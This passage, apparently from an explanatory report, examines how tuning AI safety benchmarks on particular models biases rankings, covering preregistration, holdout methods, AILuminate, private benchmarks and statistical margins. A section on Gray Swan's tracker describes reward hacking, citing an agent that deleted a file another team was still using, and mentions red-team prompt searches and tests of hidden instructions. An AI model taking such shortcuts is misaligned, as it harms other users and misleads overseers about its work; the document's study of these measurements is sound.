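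Publishing the code has a similar limit. Vaccaro points out that open code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show them the prompts and models the researchers tried and abandoned. Registering at the end of development publicly records one version and omits the rest of the development history unless the builders add it.

A group could register earlier, before it runs any draft of the benchmark on a model it intends to rate. Vaccaro's template allows for this with staged plans, in which researchers state in advance how pilot results will change the design. In one example, they switch to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 per cent.

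The content of such a rule matters as much as its date. A benchmark group could write an easy set and a hard set without using any model, then commit to using the whole hard set if the pilot models pass more than 90 per cent of the easy one. The pilot results would determine how hard the test is, but nobody would pick individual items because A failed them. The group could also register a rule to keep only the items that A fails. It would be open about its method and still end up with the ten-point gap. To remove a bias already in the test, the group needs a holdout, such as new items that it chose without checking whether the rated models fail them.

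### Where readers would find the history

A registration is of little use to readers who don't know that it exists. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single standard record of information about a benchmark, its runs and the tested models. Its framework, based on a preregistered review of 52 papers, lists "development and design preregistration" among the items to report under benchmark design, and pilots and holdouts under preparation.

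The cards don't have fields for pilot runs or for commitments made before a run. Reuel and colleagues leave these to linked preregistration systems because evaluators tend not to adopt forms that ask for information they haven't already published. This is practical, but it means a card can't list the development models unless the builders have recorded them elsewhere.

Most benchmark builders probably haven't used preregistration. When Reuel and colleagues applied their documentation format to 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7 per cent of the fields. Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, though exceptions include Han and Kim's experiment on rewriting rubrics. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted in 2025 that AI research venues didn't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held preregistration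 workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

### Cost and fast-changing models

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments is the reason to preregister them, because it lets researchers try many versions until one works. Some researchers think low cost makes preregistration pointless, since anyone who doubts a result can run another experiment. Vaccaro quotes a 2023 paper by the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote of experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Reviews of published medical research also cost little to reanalyse, yet researchers now routinely register their plans for them.

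Vaccaro has the stronger argument when it comes to benchmarks. A sceptic can easily rerun a published safety test, but will get the same biased result if the bias is in the items. Finding that bias would require new items, new personas or a different rubric, which take a lot of work to develop.

Registration also takes time. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said it had made their projects longer and more stressful, though they still recommended it overall. A benchmark group has already written most of what it would need to register, since it needs personas, a rubric and code to run the test. The extra work is mainly recording what changed between drafts and why. Software can log each run automatically, which is more reliable than asking people months later how many drafts they tried.

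A dishonest group could tune its test for months and then register it as new. Vaccaro concedes that nothing prevents this, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if researchers also share their raw outputs. If a group falsely registered "no draft run on D", a former colleague could expose the lie by producing the logs.

The speed of AI development creates another problem. A company may withdraw a registered model before the final run, or release a better one the following week. Builders can handle this by registering a rule for adding models instead of a fixed list. For example, they could commit to running the unchanged test on every new model the named companies release until the end of June. They should report the new models' scores separately, because the benchmark was tuned against some of the older models but none of the new ones.

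Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore recommends registering the exact version and the dates of use, and keeping complete records of the model's inputs and outputs. Such records can help catch mistakes like the one in Gringras's study, where the wrong version of Gemini answered the sycophancy questions.

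## Which kinds of holdout remove the bias?

A holdout removes only the bias in the part of the test that it replaces. For example, items that the builders set aside before running any model remove the bias from choosing items that one model failed, but not the bias from a rubric written around that model's replies. Removing all of the bias would take new items, new personas, a new judge and new builders, which amounts to a second benchmark.

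### What each holdout can do

| Holdout | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random items set aside before any model runs | The effect of choosing items by their results | Any fit in the personas, rubric, judge or code |
| New items written with the same personas and rubric | Luck, and the quirks of single items | Any fit that all the items share |
| Held-out models | Nothing, but they can reveal an advantage | The bias in the development models' scores |
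| New personas | A simulated user's fit to one model | Any fit in the rubric, judge or code |
| New judge | The old judge's preference for some models' answers | Any fit in the items, personas or rubric |
| Independent builders with different development models | Most of the first group's tuning | Assumptions that both groups share |

In the earlier selection example, A looked ten points worse than an equally safe B because the group had kept only the items that A failed. If the group had first set aside 500 of its 1,000 candidate items at random and chosen only from the rest, A and B would each have failed about 20 per cent of the reserved 500.

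However, most of the reserved items are easy, so the group needs many more of them to tell models apart. It can't use A to pick out the hard ones, because that would restore the bias. It could pick them using old or small models that won't be ranked, but this would disadvantage the ranked models most similar to those models.

Writing new items helps less. If the group writes 60 new conversations for the persona that flatters A into dropping the subject of suicide, A will fail those too, and the group may mistake the matching scores for evidence that the test is fair.

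Held-out models can show that a benchmark may be biased, but they don't remove the bias. In the invented benchmark, D was the only held-out chatbot of the four and came first. If all four were equally good and the test favoured none of them, D would still come first one time in four. Three held-out models that all beat three development models would be better evidence, since that would happen by chance only one time in 20. Even then, the held-out models might be newer and safer, and nobody would know how many points to add to the development models' scores to correct for the bias.

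Tests that rely on attacks especially need held-out models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval searched automatically for prompts that would make a model misbehave. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five search steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others.

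A second, independent group can replace the rubric, personas and judge all at once if it works only from a description of what the test should measure. It should also use different development models, or it may repeat the first group's bias. If the two groups' rankings of the judged models agree, tuning probably made little difference. If they don't, finding out why requires swapping the rubric, personas and judge one at a time.

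### Why a holdout wears out

Each of these holdouts works properly only once. If the group looks at the result, edits the rubric and tries again, the holdout has become part of development.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout can inflate a score. They generated random data for 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 measurements and an unrelated label, and used half of the cases for training and half as the holdout. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a rule for predicting it. The rule could do no better than chance on new data, but it scored over 63 per cent on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the measurements. Cross-validation, the common practice of splitting the data several ways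 and averaging the results, would not have fixed this.

Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can study the training data freely, but has to ask the program to check any figure, such as the accuracy of a rule. The program then follows these steps:

1. Calculate the figure on the training data and on the holdout.
2. Compare the difference with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus a little random noise.
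3. If the difference is below the threshold, report the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, report the holdout figure with some noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

On the random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

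*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solves the narrower problem of keeping public leaderboard scores accurate in machine learning competitions. Teams submit predictions repeatedly and see each score, so they can end up fitting chance features of the test data. Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, keeps part of the test data for a final private ranking, but this doesn't make the public scores accurate. The paper's method reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team can't learn from small changes in score.

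The Ladder can withhold so much because researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. The limit on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of Kaggle's method can grow with the square root of the number itself. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore multiplies the Ladder's limit by about 1.3, while Kaggle's error can grow by a factor of 10. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proved a tighter limit for a version of the Ladder that adds randomness.

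These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle competition, its leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, because the teams had hardly overfitted. The Ladder also does no better than an ordinary leaderboard if a participant opens a new account for every submission, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

### When the benchmark is what changes

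In both of these methods, the test data stay fixed while people adjust a model or an analysis. Some parts of the methods still work when people adjust the benchmark instead. Suppose someone outside the group keeps 500 recorded conversations with A. This person scores them with each new draft of the rubric and tells the group only whether A's failure rate is within 4 percentage points of the rate on the group's own transcripts. This would stop the group from fitting its rubric to chance features of a few conversations.

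The Ladder suits a group that is tuning a judge, because the group has a number to maximise, the judge's agreement with human raters on a reserved set. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 88 per cent, the custodian would report 88 per cent for a draft that reached 89 and 90 per cent for one that reached 90.6.

Neither method can detect a rubric that fits A's behavior in general. In the earlier example, the group added an exception for replies that suggest asking a trusted person to look after the user's medication. A gives that advice in the reserved conversations too, so the exception passes the custodian's check. The group has a correct estimate of how A scores under this rubric, but the check can't show that the rubric is unfair to B because it doesn't include B.

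Detecting whether a benchmark fits the particular models it was tuned on would require a sample of models rather than conversations, and there are far too few models. Blum and Hardt start from Hoeffding's bound, a standard limit on sampling error. For a failure rate measured on 12,000 independent items, the error is at most 1.2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. For an average over ten independent models, the limit is 43 points. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, but the bound assumes independence, and leading models aren't independent of one another.

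The idea of a budget still applies to held-out models. Each time a group looks at a held-out model's results and then edits the test, that model no longer counts as held out, and the group needs another.

### A rotation over five developers

A group that wants to rank every current model can't reserve any as permanent holdouts, but it can hold out each developer's models in turn. With five developers, V, W, X, Y and Z, the group builds five versions of the test, each without looking at one developer's models. It then scores each developer's models on the version built without them. For example, it scores V's models on the version built with models from W, X, Y and Z.

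In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate prompts, all models fail the same 50, and each also fails 50 that no other model fails. On a single test built from the failures of all five models, each of the five failed 33 per cent of the prompts, while an equally safe held-out model failed 17 per cent. In the rotation, each version has 250 prompts, and the model left out fails 50 of them, or 20 per cent. A later model also fails 20 per cent of any version, so the comparison is fair.

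It stops being fair when the developers' models differ in safety. Suppose Z's model has 150 failures of its own instead of 50, which makes it half as safe as the others. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model fails.

| Test | V, W, X and Y | Z | Later model, as safe as V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| One test built with all five | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
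| Rotation | 14 | 20 | 14 or 20, depending on the version |

In the rotation, every model fails 50 prompts. Z comes last only because its version has 250 prompts and the others have 350. A later model tested on Z's version would score the same as Z despite being twice as safe, because that version contains none of Z's weaknesses. Adjusting for difficulty by testing outside models on all five versions would make matters worse, because Z's version would prove about six points harder and the adjustment would remove the gap between Z and the others.

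The versions therefore need some items in common, called anchor items. These have the same wording, persona, rubric and judge in every version, and the group has to choose them without running any of the five developers' models. In the example, a random sample of the candidate items would work, and Z would fail twice as often as the others on it. Real models share more of their weaknesses than the ones in the example do, so a rotation without anchors would hide less, but the group couldn't tell how much it was hiding.

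The group would need many anchors because most of them are easy. About 200 would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that fails 10 per cent of them from one that fails 20 per cent. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 12 per cent would take about 3,800, enough that the group could publish the anchor results alone and drop the five versions. Anchors also stay in every version, so developers have more chances to train on them.

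The rotation requires developing the test five times. Someone who has read V's transcripts while working on one version can't forget them when writing the version that is supposed to ignore V, so the group would need to use separate teams or automate the tuning.

A simpler option is to expose all current models equally, by running every draft on all five and reading the same number of transcripts from each. The second row of the table shows the result when the group selects failures. Z is ranked correctly, and its failure rate stays at twice the others'. But the later model looks twice as safe as V, although the two are equally safe. If the group had mostly repaired faults in the test instead, the later model would look worse than it is, because nobody would have fixed the faults it triggers.

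Equal exposure is probably the better choice for a single comparison of the models on sale today, but it is much less suitable for a leaderboard that will keep adding models. Reading the same number of transcripts from each model also doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the benchmark, since some models' faults are easier to spot.

### Hidden prompts and reference models

AILuminate, which succeeded MLCommons' 2024 trial version, has a large holdout. Ghosh and colleagues describe two sets of 12,000 prompts that MLCommons drew at random from the same pool. Developers can request the practice set to test their own systems, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it to grade systems. It also has further prompts in reserve.

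Because the split was random, overfitting to particular practice prompts won't carry over to the official ones. But the same three suppliers wrote both sets to the same specification, and the same automated evaluator scores both. The official set can't remove a bias that comes from the suppliers or the evaluator.

The evaluator combines several language models. MLCommons trained some of them on human-labelled responses from several AI systems to practice prompts. Any of those systems that also appear in the ranking are development models for the evaluator. AILuminate lists as a possible failure an evaluator that fits the failing outputs of some systems but doesn't work on new ones. It recommends checking the evaluator on a representative sample of every new system's outputs. It also lists the possibility that prompts written with the help of language models might favour those models.

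MLCommons keeps the evaluator's exact models and training data secret so that nobody can get a perfect score by using a copy to filter a system's answers. The secrecy is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from telling which ranked systems helped to shape the evaluator.

Most of AILuminate's grades are relative to a reference. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A system that breaks the rules at most half as often as the reference gets "Very Good". "Good" extends to 1.5 times the reference rate and "Fair" to three times, with "Poor" beyond that. "Excellent" requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1 per cent, regardless of the reference.

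The reference reduces the effect of errors that affect all systems alike. For example, the evaluator fails too many safe answers, but it does this to the reference models too, so the grades change much less. The reference doesn't correct for errors that favour some systems over others. Suppose the reference and a new system both break the rules in 4 per cent of responses. If false alarms add one percentage point to the reference's rate and four to the new system's, the recorded rates are 5 and 8 per cent. The new system then has 1.6 times the reference rate and gets "Fair" instead of "Good".

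Refreshing the prompts can also introduce tuning. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a system for replacing prompts when they no longer separate AI systems well or when scores reach the ceiling. This keeps the test useful, but it makes the choice of prompts depend on how current systems perform. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, and why it was included. If it also recorded whose results led it to retire a prompt, readers would know which systems were development models.

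The new system draws on item response theory, a statistical method used for exams such as the SAT. The method estimates an item's difficulty separately from test-takers' ability. It could also put old and new sets of prompts on one scale, given enough anchor items (items that appear in both sets). AILuminate's list of safeguards already includes comparing scores on old and new prompts, though to detect leaks.

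### Who has to be kept in the dark

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions and answer keys, and the design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. After studying the SAT and four AI benchmarks, they recommend keeping the content private and making the design public.

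Their cases show the drawbacks of both public and private benchmarks. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly all its prompts and results, so anyone can check its work, but developers can also train on its questions. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, uses private questions that outsiders can't examine. Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that tasks in that data may resemble those in its tests. They also see a risk that the owner of any private benchmark will shape it to favour paying clients or affiliated models.

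Keeping the prompts secret stops developers from training on them, but the benchmark's builders may still have chosen them by watching model A fail. Secrecy can also make this tuning harder to detect, because outsiders can't read the prompts and notice if they all exploit the same weakness. Truong and colleagues recommend a public design, which would help if it included the development history, but they don't ask builders to publish that history.

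*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that took secrecy about as far as it can go. Google DeepMind and outside partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment, where Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's internal parameters. The prompts came from non-public sets reserved by MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This is a strong defence against leaks, but if the builders of such a set had earlier dropped prompts because Gemini models passed them, the score would still reflect that choice.

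A holdout guards against tuning only if the benchmark's builders don't learn how any ranked model does on the reserved items until they have finished editing the test. Hiding the prompts from model developers is not enough. The builders can know every reserved item, provided they haven't seen the results.

### Too few independent models

A held-out model is much less informative if it closely resembles a development model. Suppose the group in the selection example uses A's successor as its held-out model. If the two models' failure probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, the successor fails 38 per cent of the items chosen from A's failures, compared with 40 per cent for A. The group would see a gap of two points, instead of the ten it saw with B, and conclude that its selection had little effect.

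Leaving out all of a developer's models at once, as the rotation does, avoids this problem within a company but not between companies. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some also train on the outputs of other companies' models. Suppose, in the earlier example with five equally safe models, that W trained its model on the outputs of V's, so the two share all their weaknesses. The version built without V still contains the prompts that W failed, and V fails those too. V therefore fails 100 of the 250 prompts in its version, or 40 per cent, and so does W. X, Y and Z each fail 50 of the 200 in theirs, or 25 per cent.

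The group can fix this by treating V and W as one family and leaving both out of the version used to test them. Both then fail 25 per cent of the prompts, like the other models. But the group has to know about the connection already, or discover it by comparing which unselected prompts the models fail. Merging the two also leaves only four families to rotate, and only three to build V and W's version.

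## How can a reader tell whether a published result was affected?

A reader can often work out from a benchmark's documentation whether tuning could have changed its ranking. To estimate the size of the change, they need new results from a development model and a held-out model on items that the builders chose without looking at either model's answers.

### Questions to put to a benchmark paper

Four questions cover most of what a reader needs to know:

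1. Which models did the builders run before they fixed the items, personas, rubric, judge and code?
2. What did they change after seeing the results, and which model's results prompted each change?
3. Does the ranking include any of those models or their close relatives?
4. Do the published scores come from a fresh run, on items that the builders chose without seeing how the ranked models did on them?

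The relevant details may be scattered. A paper's section on data collection might name the models that filtered its items, while an appendix names the models that helped adjust its judge. If the code is public, its history may show when the rubric last changed.

Release dates can supply some of the missing information about which models the builders used to develop a test. If a company finished a model after the builders had fixed the whole test, that model is held out. A model that already existed could be a held-out model or a development model. When builders revise a published test, every model that ran on version 1 becomes a possible development model for version 2.

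Readers can also count how few items would reverse a result. In the invented distress benchmark, D passed 44 of the 60 conversations and A passed 41, so three items that A fails and D passes could account for the whole lead. The group had replaced 35 items during development, so the lead is very weak evidence that D is better than A. If D had passed 58, tuning would have had to produce a 17-conversation lead, which is possible but much less likely.

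### A current ranking of agents that cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to report results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The benchmark ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

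*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

Gray Swan states that its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. It keeps the items private to keep them out of training data. The tracker's front page doesn't name the models the researchers tried while writing the scenarios or say when the scenarios were finalized, but a reader can look for both in the methodology and benchmark pages. The launch date doesn't show when the scenarios were finalized, because the reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated about two weeks earlier. Models released from now on will be held out for any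 scenario that Gray Swan leaves unchanged.

Until a reader has those answers, the best guide is the size of the gap between two models' scores. In a benchmark of 25 scenarios, a scenario in which a model always cheats adds four points to its score. The choice of a single scenario could therefore produce the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the confidence interval doesn't account for scenarios being chosen based on the models' results. Tuning could explain all of the 50-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 only if, in about half the scenarios, Grok always cheats and Astra never does.

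Gray Swan publishes the data for each model and environment, according to Faisal, and the 25 scenarios span 11 environments. A reader can therefore leave out one environment at a time and check whether two models swap ranks. If they do, their order depends on that environment, though the data won't show why Gray Swan included it.

For its attack tests, Gray Swan draws on public competitions in which people try to break models. It has held 19 since September 2024, involving 147 models. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking, which should stop them from singling out a company. But the models they attacked are still development models for any attack that Gray Swan reuses in a benchmark. One of these benchmarks, which tests agents on instructions hidden in material they read, is in version 2.0, so a reader should also ask which models' results led to the revision.

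Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. If Gray Swan changed a public scenario because of a private run, the client's model would become a development model without appearing in any public draft. Gray Swan is also working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model the tracker already ranks. Readers of those benchmarks will want to know whether the builders tested drafts on Nemotron.

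### Comparing the gap on tuned and fresh items

Suppose someone can run more tests. They run both development model A and held-out model B on 200 tuned items and on 200 fresh items that the builders set aside at random. The failure rates match those in the earlier selection example.

| Items | A fails | B fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Fresh | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

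The estimated bias is the gap between A and B on the tuned items minus their gap on the fresh items, or 10 points. If A had failed 24 per cent of the fresh items, it would really be four points worse than B, and the estimated bias would be six points. A negative estimate would mean that tuning had favoured A, as repairs to the code often do. A's failure rate on the tuned items has to come from a new run, because A failed all of them in the run that selected them, and using that run would raise the estimate to 70 points.

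Four measured rates go into this estimate, and each brings some sampling error. The variance of a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent items is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding the four variances, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin:

1.96 × √[(0.24 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 200] ≈ 0.12

The estimate is therefore 10 points, give or take 12, which is compatible with no bias. With 1,000 items in each of the four cells, the margin would fall to about 5 points, and the same estimate would be clear evidence of bias. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report single figures without confidence intervals like these.

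Running both models on the same items usually narrows the margin, because an item that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With 200 items and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests, the margin shrinks from 12 points to about 9. At the much lower correlation in the worked example, it stays above 11.

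Repeating each item also helps. In the example, running every item five times cuts the margin to about 8 points without any pairing. Using the same number of runs on five times as many items would cut it to 5, so repeats make sense mainly when new items are hard to write.

All these margins assume independent items, but benchmark items often come in families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average family size and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. If the 200 items come from 20 templates with ten variants each, and *ρ* is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 105 independent items, and the margin grows from 12 points to about 17.

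The gap between two models can also grow simply because the items are harder. Suppose A fails 10 per cent of easy fresh items and B fails 5 per cent, while on harder items that nobody tuned they fail 40 and 20 per cent. The gap rises from 5 points to 20, and the method would wrongly count the extra 15 points as bias. Comparing ratios as well guards against this mistake. Here A fails twice as often as B on both sets, whereas in the table above the ratio rises from 1 to 1.33. Fresh items of similar difficulty would be better still, provided the builders judge difficulty without using A or B.

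The comparison, like any holdout of items, also misses bias in the rubric, personas, judge or code, because that bias affects both sets and cancels out of the estimate.

### Which claims survive tuning

Some claims lose little even when the builders have tuned a test heavily. The table runs from the sturdiest to the weakest.

| Claim | What tuning does to it |
|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | Almost nothing |
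| One development model is safer than another | Little, if the builders used both in the same way |
| A new model is safer than its predecessor | Failure-based selection on the predecessor can produce this result by itself |
| A held-out model is safer than a development model from another company | Selection and repairs can push it either way, often by more |
| The model fails this often in ordinary use | Makes an already unsupported claim worse |

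Tuning helps show which failures a model is capable of, because a search aimed at one model finds more of its failures. Kaur points out that a reproducible harmful output is good evidence that the model is capable of it, whereas clean runs are almost no evidence about capability when the failure is rare. In describing its own audits, Anthropic says that how much a failure matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

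New models are above other held-out models in the table because a successor usually shares many of its predecessor's weaknesses, which reduces the bias. But the real improvement may also be small, so even a small bias can matter.

Comparisons between companies are more likely to be affected. Anthropic acknowledges that failure rates might differ across models partly because it has not found the version of a set-up that would produce similar failures in each one.

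Kaur offers a way to quantify that problem. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the tested model is unsafe by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). An ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails one in 2,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5, so a reader can learn little from a high attack success rate alone.

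Evaluators can estimate the first of these rates by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. But if they developed the campaign on that same model, A, and it would work on only 30 per cent of unsafe models that are unlike A, then a failed campaign against B lowers the odds that B is unsafe by a factor of about 1.3 (0.9 divided by 0.7) instead of nine. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate on an unsafe model that they didn't use to develop the campaign.

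They also have to count trials honestly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the previous reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. By the same reasoning, a group that revises a persona through ten rounds has completed one search, and would have to start from scratch to complete a second.

### What an observed rate supports

Kaur stresses that a failure rate depends on the method of drawing out failures and the scoring rule, as well as on the model. For a fixed method and rule, Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a model must pass without a failure to support a given claim. The columns show the failure rate of the unsafe model that the test is meant to rule out. When the claim is about odds, the alternative is a model that fails half as often.

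| Claim after a clean run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that the model is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds that the model is unsafe fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support every claim in the first column but none in the others. If a model has no failures on it, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model's failure rate is at most about 1 in 174.

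Ranking two models takes more data than supporting any of the claims in the first column. If one model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even with a test that looks for a difference in only one direction. The chance would be 23 per cent with AdvBench and 19 per cent with HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. Many close rankings would therefore be unreliable even if nobody had tuned the benchmark.

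These figures apply to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no data on those. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark's failure rate an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", a word that encourages readers to generalise.

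A reader can also check whether a failure rate counts prompts or responses. In its report on Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but Anthropic didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers can therefore calculate that about 1.2 per cent of prompts produced a bad response, but not what percentage of responses were bad, which would better show how often users receive one.

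### What reviews ask builders to disclose

Reviews of benchmark practice have found large gaps in reporting, but they have mostly not looked at which models builders used in development. Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found a statement of the excluded risks in only 72, or 34 per cent. The review's three main criticisms, none of which concerns the models used in development, are that benchmarks concentrate on known risks, rely on crude pass rates and use measures that may not track real harm.

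*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, makes eight main recommendations, including preparing for contamination, acknowledging the limits of reused datasets and comparing models with proper statistics. None is specifically about the models used during a benchmark's development. Another recommendation is to analyse errors, which is good advice but can itself lead to tuning.

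Kaur made a preliminary check of nine public disclosures about leading models. Only one result in them came with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials, and none of the nine explained how results clustered. Kaur's proposed 22-field reporting template would fix both omissions. One field records the success rate of attacks from held-out families, which helps to show whether a model has only learned to resist familiar attacks. The template has no field for the models testers used to develop the attacks, although Vaccaro's preregistration template includes a question about pilot models. Adding a row to Kaur's template for the models run on earlier drafts of the benchmark would show readers which of the ranked models are held out.
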